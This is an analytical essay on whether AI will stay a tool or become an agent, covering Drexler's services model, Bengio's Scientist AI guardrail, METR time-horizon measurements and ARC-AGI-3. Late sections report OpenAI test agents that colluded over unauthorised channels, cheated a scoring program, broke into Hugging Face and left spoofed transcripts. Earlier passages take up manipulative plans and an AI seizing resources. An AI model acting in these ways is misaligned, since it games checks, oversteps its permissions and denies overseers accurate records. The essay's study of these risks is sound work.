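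His detailed case is stronger. A system that can choose its data often needs much less of it. Suppose a street floods once the river passes some level between 0 and 10 metres, and a program has to find that level to the nearest centimetre. There are about 1,000 possible answers. If the program learns only from river levels picked at random, it will need roughly 1,000 examples to pin down the answer. If it can choose which levels to ask about, it can start at 5 metres and rule out half the remaining range with each question. Ten questions are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Statisticians call this active learning. On toy problems like this one, the number of examples it needs grows with the logarithm of the precision required instead of in proportion to it.

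Neural networks can also choose to focus on the most relevant parts of an input (a method called attention), spend longer on hard questions, or help design other networks. Gwern treats all of these choices as actions and concludes that the most capable systems will be agents at every level.

But these actions differ in whether they affect the world. A program that selects which paragraph of a report to read twice doesn't affect it, and the person who asked for the summary still chooses what to do with it. In the flood example, the program could get its ten answers from old records or a simulation. Its learning would only involve the kind of action that the tool assumption rules out if it had to raise the river to get those answers.

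The Go program AlphaGo became far better than any human player without that. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games. It then improved from professional level by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the records. All of this happened on simulated boards. A Go student could use the finished program purely as an adviser, asking it for the best move and then playing whatever she liked.

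Some skills are hard to learn without trying them. A robot arm has to make a long series of precise movements to pick up a cup, and a collection of random arm movements may not contain a single successful grip. A system that only studies the collection would then have nothing to learn from, so it has to try something, see what happens and try again. Similarly, a system can only learn how recommendations change viewers' habits by recommending things to viewers. According to Gwern, YouTube switched from predicting the next video to a learning method that takes account of the later effects of each recommendation, and its lead developer called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years.

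Karnofsky had a partial answer to this. A tool can treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, report what should be collected and why. People can then collect the data themselves or approve the tool's plan to collect it. Once they have seen that its proposals in some area are sensible, they can let it skip some approvals. This would work well for a program that needs data from one more river gauge, but it would be unworkable for a robot that needs a million attempts at picking up cups. A developer could, however, let the robot practise in a closed room and restrict it later.

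That leaves open what sort of system the training produces. *Tools versus agents*, another forum post, suggests that it might be impossible to produce a superintelligent AI without giving it goals at some point in its development, and that its builders would then have to be sure they had removed them. Yudkowsky has more recently taken a similar view. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies his book with Nate Soares, claims that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. If so, a developer who wanted a very capable adviser might get something with aims of its own. Only experiments can settle whether training has this effect, and the benefits of choosing one's own data don't establish that it does.

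### The safety argument: harmful plans that people carry out

Suppose none of this happens and a tool-AGI only prints plans. Karnofsky thought it would be far safer than an agent, mainly because it would have no reason to deceive anyone. But a plan can do harm without deception. Officials might ask for the cheapest way to keep a city's low-lying districts dry, and the highest-scoring plan might send the water into a village downstream because nobody included the village in P. Gwern, citing Stuart Armstrong, warns that a summary may leave out the drawback people would care about most. He adds that the more people trust such a system, the less they will check.

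According to a summary on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, Yudkowsky replied that tool AI has similar difficulties of specification and safety. He thought "just make suggestions" sounded simple only because it was in English. Karnofsky had sketched a program that scores every possible action by how well it maximizes a parameter P, but no program could do that for a serious problem. A real program would have to take shortcuts, so its plan would depend on those shortcuts as well as on P.

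Explaining the plan is difficult too. If a chess program recommends moving a pawn, the full reason may be billions of possible continuations. If a tool-AGI prints the DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure a cancer, biologists may not even be able to confirm that the protein will fold into the right shape, so they would have to trust the answer or not use it.

The obvious fix is to score the explanation as well, by how accurate the reader's beliefs are after reading it. Yudkowsky adapted a reader's example to show how this could fail. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease, and the program replies that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the reply true and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

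How likely this is depends on what the program predicts, as a commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* explained. It could predict what would happen if people carried out the plan. Then sounding attractive doesn't improve a plan's score, and the message to the patient scores badly, because telling someone that he will die doesn't treat anything. Or it could predict what would happen if it printed these particular words. Then it would be choosing words for their effect on the reader, which is manipulation even if nobody intended it. Designers would want the first kind of prediction, which would remove much of the danger but wouldn't save the village.

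The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more radical objection in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gwern quotes at length. A very capable program would need to plan its own search for an answer, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. It might find that the search would go better if it first acquired more computers and got rid of anyone who might interrupt it. If it acted on that plan, catastrophe would come before it gave any advice. Bostrom concluded that it would be better to build the system openly as an agent, so that its programmers could more easily see what it was aiming for.

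For this to happen, the program needs some way of acting during the search, such as an internet connection or control over other machines, and designers can withhold those. Bostrom is right that calling the program a tool doesn't mean they have done so. His preference for an open agent is less persuasive, because a person who reads a plan before anyone acts on it can refuse it. That gives some protection whenever she understands the plan well enough to see what is wrong.

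She might also read the plan, understand it perfectly and agree to hand over control. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of its owner's most effective resources, so the best plan for almost any goal will use it. If a city asked a tool-AGI how to run its pumps, the AI might truthfully answer that they would work better if it ran them, and the city could agree without being deceived. *Tools versus agents* adds that the plans such an AI rates highly will tend to bring people back to it for more advice.

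### How far competition reaches

Karnofsky had heard the argument that people would build agents to gain power and get ahead of rival teams. He replied that, if so, the remedy was security measures to stop people launching unsafe agents, since anyone reckless enough to launch one would ignore theories about safe goals. That is a reasonable point about the Singularity Institute's research, but in making it he concedes that a good design won't keep AI a tool if enough people prefer agents.

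Competition is a reason to expect that someone will build agents, because one developer who expects to profit is enough, and AI companies have since built them. It is not a reason to expect agents to take over every job. Spreadsheets still wait for user input, because nobody loses business as a result. The pressure to use agents is strongest where decisions are frequent, mistakes do little damage and a rival can exploit a delay, as in high-speed trading. It is weak where decisions are rare, or where every competitor has to obey the same rule about human approval.

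High stakes don't always favour keeping a person in charge. Gwern describes how the United States military insisted it would never use fully autonomous drones, yet by 2019 was discussing, in its own papers, weapons that people could only audit afterwards. Human review is dangerous as well as expensive when an enemy can shoot first. Floods can be fast too, but a river doesn't speed up because a neighbouring city has automated its flood gates, and a city that keeps an engineer in charge of its own gates may pay more for pumping but can't be displaced by a rival.

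The tool assumption is about all AI, so a single lasting exception makes it false. A plan for one city's flood defences can rely on the much narrower assumption that the people who run the floodgates will continue to want, or be required, to approve what the software proposes. A forecast of economic growth or emissions falls in between. A few autonomous trading programs need not invalidate it, but forecasters have to estimate how much of the world's work consists of decisions that nobody will pay to review.

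## Designs for capable AI that does not act: Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

Karnofsky only sketched his tool-AGI, and Yudkowsky objected that no real program could be so simple. Two later designs are much more detailed. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, would get general ability by combining many limited services. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, would build a system that explains and predicts but has no preference about what happens.

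### General ability from limited services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, starts from the fact that companies already sell AI as services. A translation service, for example, takes in a text and returns a translation, which completes its task. It may need very broad knowledge, since nobody can translate a chemistry textbook well without knowing some chemistry, but it uses that knowledge only to translate.

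Drexler calls tasks such as translation bounded, because they have a limited result and limited time and computing power for reaching it. Bostrom feared that a capable program would gather computers and get rid of anyone who might interrupt it, but Drexler answers that this applies to goals about the indefinite future. A translator trained for quality and speed will score worse if it spends its time acquiring computers, so further training should keep it focused on translating, however much it knows about the world.

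No single service has to be general, because some services develop new ones. Drexler reasons that if AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research. Each improvement then speeds up the next, and the services come closer to covering everything people want done. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. That AI can eventually automate every human task is a strong assumption, and someone who thinks AGI is impossible will reject it. But if general AI is possible, Drexler's argument suggests that nobody needs to build it as a single agent that keeps rewriting itself.

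This picture is easier to accept because AI development usually separates learning from doing. A person learns to drive and then drives with the same brain, but a car company can collect the experience of thousands of self-driving cars, train and test a new version centrally, and send it out to cars that do no learning of their own and so cannot change how they drive.

### One request, followed through

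Drexler lists the tasks that lie between a customer's request and a working product. If a city wanted flood warnings for its care homes, and no such product existed, they might go like this:

1. An official describes what she wants. An interpreting service turns this into a specification: the chance that each home will flood in the next six hours.
2. A service that predicts what people approve of checks the specification, and warns that families would object if the system published residents' medical details.
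3. A clarifying service asks the official how many false alarms she would accept for each flood caught.
4. A design service offers a cheap version that relies on river gauges and an expensive one that adds street sensors. She picks the cheap one.
5. A development service trains the program on twenty years of records, and a testing service tries it on storms that the training left out.
6. Once the city is using the program, a monitoring service compares its warnings with what actually happened.
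7. A feedback service finds that six hours is too short for homes with bedridden residents. An upgrade service trains and tests a twelve-hour version, and the official approves it.

Each service receives an input, returns a result and stops. None has the job of protecting the city until 2060, and none could do the work of all the others. But the city was still able to get something new by asking for it, and that ability is much of what people would want from an AGI.

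The official also made several decisions along the way. Drexler doesn't think such decisions slow the work much, because a developer has to find out what the customer wants to be able to deliver it. He would let basic research, such as the search for better training methods, run quickly with little supervision, but keep people closely involved in products that affect the world.

### Would anyone keep the services separate?

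The city might prefer to buy one system that does everything without further input. An investor has even more reason to want this, because she would like to tell a system to make as much money as it can and then leave it alone. Separate services can do the work for her, but she has to keep deciding what to ask for.

Drexler replies that integration can be a service too. Some services combine and coordinate others, so the customer sees one product. Because services can also develop new services, he thinks a self-transforming agent would offer customers almost nothing extra, and that the incentive to build one is therefore "remarkably small". He also expects the services to come first, because anyone able to build such an agent could more easily build services with the same technology.

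I doubt the investor would be satisfied, and few customers care whether a product rewrites its own code.

She would pay for an ordinary agent that makes the decisions for her, and CAIS doesn't remove that demand or the cost pressures that Gwern described. Drexler accepts that the need for speed can push people to hand over tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields, but he expects them to keep strategic decisions, where they have time to judge the advice they get.

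A single large language model can now translate, write code and summarise court rulings, whereas in 2019 it was natural to imagine a separately trained system for each task. This is compatible with CAIS, since a company can sell the same model as three services with different permissions. But it makes the services much easier to integrate, because someone who wants an agent can give one model a bigger task instead of connecting dozens of products.

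Services could also add up to an agent without anyone intending it. Suppose the city lets the monitoring service send requests directly to the design service and lets upgrades install automatically. The monitoring service detects rising flood losses, a design service proposes more sensors, a purchasing service orders them, and the cycle starts again. Each task takes minutes, but the chain pursues lower flood losses for decades. Similarly, a company can pursue profit for a century even though no employee stays that long.

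Drexler replies that a system with many parts is not equivalent to a single agent, even if every part is an agent. The parts can have different tasks and check one another, and developers can restrict the information and resources each one gets. That is true of many systems, but the city connected its services in a way that gives them a shared aim. Drexler acknowledges that competition might produce strategic behaviour in systems that are not nominally agents, and says that how to avoid this needs further study.

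CAIS is also looser than the tool assumption because its services include developing "stable, task-oriented AI agents". Drexler aims to make a single, self-transforming general agent unnecessary, but CAIS could still include many limited agents.

### How the Scientist AI would explain and predict

Bengio and his colleagues proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals, and affordances (the actions open to it) to be a dangerous agent. The Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as its builders could give it, no goals, and almost no affordances, since it could only return probabilities.

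It has two parts. The first, called the world model, proposes theories of what caused the data. It gives each theory T a weight according to

weight of T ∝ 2^(−length of T in bits) × P(data | T).

The first factor favours simple theories, because every extra bit needed to state a theory halves its weight. The second favours theories that make the observed data likely.

For example, a street keeps flooding. One theory is that heavy rain overwhelms the drains, and another is that high tides push river water back up them. Suppose the tide theory takes two more bits to state, so the rain theory starts out four times as probable. But some of the floods came on dry days, which makes the records eight times as probable under the tide theory. The tide theory ends up ahead by two to one, with a probability of 2/3 against 1/3. (These numbers are invented, and a real system would compare far more than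 two theories.)

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Suppose an official asks whether the street will flood tonight, with a high tide and no rain. If the chance is 80% under the tide theory and 1% under the rain theory, the answer is 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 1%, or about 54%. A system that picked the best theory would answer 80%, which is too confident given the evidence.

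Real questions involve too many theories and unknown facts for anyone to calculate this average exactly, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate it. Its developers could train it largely on imaginary cases generated by the world model. AlphaGo could generate as many practice games as it needed from a short set of rules, and Bengio and his colleagues hope that theories of the real world can generate training cases in the same way, so that better answers will depend more on computing power than on new data. Such training can't help if the world model never generates the right theory, and they acknowledge that no practical search can guarantee finding it.

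The training data would also separate facts from what people say. Suppose a contractor's brochure claims that a levee is safe. A language model learns from it that brochures contain such sentences. The Scientist AI would record that the contractor wrote the sentence, then infer possible explanations, such as that the levee is safe or that the contractor wanted to be paid. An official could then ask whether the levee is safe and get an answer about the levee itself, rather than a prediction of what someone would write about it.

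The design can also suggest experiments. It would estimate which observation should most reduce the uncertainty between theories, and people would then make that observation. In the drain example, someone could look inside the drain at high tide on a dry day, because the tide theory predicts water and the rain theory doesn't. Karnofsky's answer to the learning argument divides the work between system and people in the same way.

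### Using it as a check on agents

Bengio and his colleagues expect that companies may build agents anyway, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. An agent would submit each action before carrying it out, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the guardrail would block the action if that probability was above a limit set by people.

Averaging over theories is useful here too. Suppose an agent proposes switching off the pumps to save electricity in a different street, where the rain theory is 95% likely and the tide theory 5%. If the chance of a flood is 1% under the rain theory and 80% under the tide theory, the average is about 5%. A city with a limit of 2% would block the action, while a guardrail that used only the likelier theory would allow it.

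A limit on the risk of each action doesn't control the total risk, though. An agent that takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of causing harm at least once. The guardrail would have to evaluate whole plans as well as their steps, which is much harder.

The guardrail would also have to understand the agent's plans. Bengio says in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, a guardrail for the most capable agents will need a predictor of similar capability, and someone will have to pay for both the agent and the predictor.

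### What LawZero has done so far

Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the design. Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy* reports his view that people don't need agents to get the benefits of AI. According to TRT World, LawZero started with $30 million and just over a dozen researchers. It planned to demonstrate the method using open-source models, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on the scale of the leading systems.

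LawZero has run some experiments on existing language models. In one described on its *Research* page, Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues blanked out some of a model's internal signals, or added random noise to them, while it processed a particular sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes blank out signals during training, a model might detect that it is being trained and then behave differently afterwards. This is a reason for caution about building a guardrail out of a language model, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

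LawZero's main theoretical result concerns the predictor, the part that answers questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the predictor's training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that developers never reward it for what happens after people see its answers. If a city follows a forecast and avoids a flood, developers can add the event to the data for a later version, but they can't use it to reward the current version or to choose between two versions. By contrast, developers reward many chatbots for answers that people like, which can teach the chatbots to flatter.

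The paper then puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

If all possible predictors are grouped by their score on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. C is the most by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. With the same R and a C of one billion, the limit would be 1, so it would not rule out any probability.

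Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. To help cause a disaster, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger on many related questions, consistently enough for the guardrail to miss it. If its errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of 100 underestimates in a row would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. But errors often share a cause. If the data contain no floods of a certain kind, the predictor may underestimate the risk of all such floods. The paper sets this problem aside by measuring safety against the best conclusion from the available data, which may also miss a hazard.

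LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that C is small because the training never rewards harmful outcomes, so it has no direct reason to favour dangerous predictors. This is plausible but needs testing, and the paper proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The case for a small R is strongest for a randomly initialised network, which is very unlikely to contain a coordinated plan. It is weaker if developers start from an existing language model, which has already learned from text written by people who had plans.

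A predictor may also influence events just by being accurate. A public forecast that a bank will probably fail may lead depositors to withdraw their money and make it fail, while a forecast that the bank is safe may let it survive. Either forecast could come true, so accuracy alone can't settle which one to give. The 2025 proposal was to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This avoids the problem but is less useful for flood warnings, which are meant to be seen. In the 2026 version, the predictor estimates the effect of each possible announcement, and separate code chooses between them using rules that people can inspect.

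Much of the system remains a proposal. The 2026 paper specifies what the program that separates facts from claims must do, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. Later that July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA that would help it train and evaluate the core components at scale. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) quotes Bengio as very convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals, though he acknowledges that most leading companies are still betting on agents.

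### Turning a predictor into an agent

Even a finished Scientist AI could become part of an agent with very little extra programming. For example, a short program could describe the situation at a pumping station, list possible actions, and query the AI for the probability that each would keep the station running all winter. If the AI gave 70% for ordering two pumps and 55% for repairing the old ones, the program would order the pumps, add the result to its description and repeat the process.

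The predictor only answers questions, but combining it with the program creates an agent. The program supplies the goal, a memory of what has happened and a way to spend money, while the predictor supplies the intelligence. This requires no retraining, so a proof that the predictor has no goals doesn't prevent someone from building such an agent.

Bengio and his colleagues raised this problem themselves in 2025. They designed the Scientist AI to answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, so it wouldn't form such a loop by itself. If a user built one, a second copy of the Scientist AI could check each question and answer, and withhold any answer that was too likely to cause harm. They also called for secure control over access to the system, and for laws and treaties, because they didn't think technical measures would be enough.

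By 2026 they were treating the loop as a legitimate way to use the predictor. Any agency the system needs goes into separate code that people can read, and the guardrail checks what that code does. This improves on an agent whose goals are hidden among billions of learned numbers, because an auditor can look up the program's goal. But the safety result covers only the predictor, not agents built on top of it, deliberate misuse or several predictors interacting. LawZero says agentic extensions are among its current research directions.

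The loop objection therefore shows that a Scientist AI, like Karnofsky's tool-AGI, would stay a tool only where its owners or the law kept it one, not that the predictor has hidden goals. Bengio and his colleagues address the worry that the tool might have aims of its own much more fully than Karnofsky did.

### Capable tools in long-run scenarios

Both designs would allow AI to be highly capable. The services in CAIS could together cover nearly all cognitive work, and a Scientist AI good enough to check the actions of the most capable agents would have to understand whatever they understood. Either design could therefore count as AGI, under a definition that doesn't require autonomy, while people still chose what to do.

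A scenario writer who assumes that AI remains a tool therefore still has to specify how capable it is. Suppose a better battery needs eight years of research and six years of factory building. A Scientist AI that cut the research to one year would bring the battery to market in seven years instead of fourteen, even if people approved and carried out every experiment. A model that assumed research would not speed up because AI systems were not agents would leave out this gain.

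The effect on emissions could go either way, because the same system could help an oil company find cheaper oil just as readily. Drexler expects automated AI research to bring ordinary problems such as misuse and economic disruption sooner than people anticipate, even if nobody builds a general agent. A scenario in which people keep control of AI can therefore include very rapid change, and its results will depend heavily on what they ask the AI to do.

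## What the AI agents of 2025 and 2026 show

LawZero is still working on its predictor, but AI companies already run thousands of agents. Researchers can now measure what an agent does when people leave it alone with a task. After a break-in in the summer of 2026, they also had to reconstruct agent behavior.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

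*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's current procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. Professionals with about five years' experience on average do the tasks as quickly as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses an expert's estimate instead. An AI agent attempts each task six times, working through the steps by itself, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

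Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. The chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person t minutes is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and b is 1. The agent then has an 80% chance on a 15-minute task, 50% on a one-hour task and 20% on a four-hour task.

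A one-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people about an hour. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers another fault.

### From one hour to at least sixteen

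In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a 50% time horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, with a confidence interval of 32 to 106 minutes, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report in The Decoder, gives that model's time horizon as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

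Going from one hour to 16 hours takes four doublings, and METR added the two models to its chart 13 months apart. Kwa and colleagues had found one doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, there would have been fewer than two doublings in 13 months.

METR changed its method between the two figures. The 60-minute figure comes from the table it published in January, when it enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. In March it corrected a mistake in its statistical model, so only the Mythos figure includes that correction. Enlarging the suite raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55% and lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, but changes of this size are much too small to explain a sixteenfold rise.

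The top of the scale is a bigger problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, since only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. Of the 31 tasks that take at least eight hours, METR had timed people on only five and used estimates for the rest. "At least 16 hours" therefore mostly marks the point where the test runs out of hard tasks. Still, even the interval's lower bound is more than eight times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

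Two reanalyses from late 2026 support the trend more than the exact values. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has all been in the harder range. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which remains untested.

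### How much help agents need at work

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. An engineer with ten years in the same job might need twenty minutes. A program scores the result, but an employer also cares whether a colleague can maintain it. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found that horizons outside software follow similar exponential trends but at very different levels.

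OpenAI's records of its own research are closer to ordinary work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention over the previous six months. Suppose that agents attempted 100 such tasks and succeeded at 80. Fewer than 40 of the successes would have been unaided. Even if all 100 had succeeded, fewer than 50 would have been, so a strict 50% time horizon on this work would be under eight hours. (This is a little harsh, because some of the agents might have managed without the help they got, and the six months include older models.)

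Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have taken METR's chart far too literally. He compares it with data on how people at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that agents there handle much shorter tasks than extrapolations of the chart predict. He also finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that agents completed inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than forecast. He attributes the gap to the need for automatic scoring, which he says leads people to choose clear-cut tasks.

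That is a good reason to distrust a forecast that AI will soon do a year's work unaided, but it gives little support to the assumption that AI will remain a tool. Whatever the exact time horizon, AI is no longer confined to short jobs in which a person directs every step. An engineer who steps in once or twice during a task that would have taken her a day is not directing each step, and in the remaining cases nobody stepped in.

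### Steps that nobody assigned

In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents strayed from their task while nobody was choosing their steps.

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI later said the models communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and entered other organisations' systems. The main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI called these actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

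Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI for six days and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unapproved message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the test, then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept it. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents were trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

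This case has the same structure as the earlier example of the pump agent that starts negotiating with a farmer. OpenAI's staff chose the test and launched the agents, so on the loosest reading of the tool assumption the agents were still doing a task that people directed. But nobody had asked them to pool their efforts or break into a company that had no part in the test. The motive that the investigators reconstructed, trying to score well, is enough to explain what the agents did without supposing that they had some private ambition.

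The incident is weak evidence of how often this would happen with a commercial product, because the tests called for hacking, OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards, and the model mainly responsible was an internal research model. The outside investigation was also narrow. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, whereas OpenAI's technical report traces unexpected communication between agents back to May. The investigators say that, for that week in July, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in their report.

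According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. This makes it harder to supervise agents by reading their records afterwards, as managers usually do when they can't watch every step.

AI agents are therefore still limited in independent action only in the sense that people start the task and set its goal. People no longer have to choose or approve each action. Companies could require approval before each action for particular jobs, but they would be restricting agents that can already act without it.

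### Learning games without instructions

An agent can work alone for hours and still be narrow, so none of this settles whether AI is becoming general. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize, comes closer. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach the goal. People can solve every game.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

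The same page gives a second score of 99.9%, and the difference comes from the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that controls which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. The other harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing companies because every model gets the same harness, while the 99.9% is a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's full system could get out of Astra.

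ARC Prize had also counted the actions that about 500 members of the public needed. With OpenAI's features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It often invented a compact notation for each game to record where the objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next. But the run that produced the 62.7% result cost about $26,000, enough to pay ARC Prize's human testers for some 2,000 attempts at a game.

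The Next Web says that OpenAI declared the "AGI era" based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but declined to call Astra an AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The games are small closed worlds with fixed rules and definite goals. A city planning its flood defences has none of these. Its planners can't replay a storm until they discover the rule behind it, and they have to decide for themselves how much flooding is acceptable.

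Astra's result is evidence against one version of the ceiling on generality, the idea that AI can handle only situations like those in its training data. It does not show whether AI can do nearly all cognitive work.

### Research questions without an answer key

Research is a harder test because it can take months to find out whether a question was worth asking. AI research matters especially because agents able to do all of it could help build more general successors.

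In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", its name for AI that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision. The intern seems to do little of this so far. eWeek reports that high-level planning was a small part of what OpenAI's agents did, and much of their work was coding, running evaluations and fixing infrastructure.

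Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly on open-ended research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

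The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors who have spent months on one answer may judge a different one harshly. But they know better than anyone else what a useful answer needs to include, and the alternative, blind peer review, is overstretched and erratic.

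METR found a similar pattern when it added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

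A likely cause is the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works very well when a computer can check the answer at once, as it can with code and much of mathematics. It is much harder to train a model this way to choose a research direction, because success may be difficult to define and take a year to confirm.

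Anthropic's account of its own work is consistent with this. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, the company said that it had measured parts of its AI research and that Claude was not fully autonomous on any of them.

However, AI can speed up research a lot without being fully autonomous. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published their conclusions on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, even though Anthropic's researchers said they used it mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them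 work up to 12 times faster. As with the insurance reviewer, though, the steps that AI doesn't speed up hold back the rest. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed the bulk of the evidence METR considered most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

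AI has therefore not yet become general under demanding definitions of AGI, including ARC Prize's and the report's own, which requires AI to do nearly all cognitive work. Chen and colleagues would say it already has, since they don't require the kind of discovery at which these agents failed.

### Could the remaining limits be permanent?

AI agents were weak at open-ended work in 2026, but this may no longer be true in 2100, or even in 2030. Anyone who assumes that AI will remain a tool needs a reason to think the weakness will last.

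Before it launched ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people to learn a new game, even once it could win. About six months later, Astra needed fewer actions than people. The record is a reason to be cautious about treating a current weakness as permanent. But success at games is limited evidence that the same methods will work in research, because a game gives a clear signal when a level is complete and research often has no such signal.

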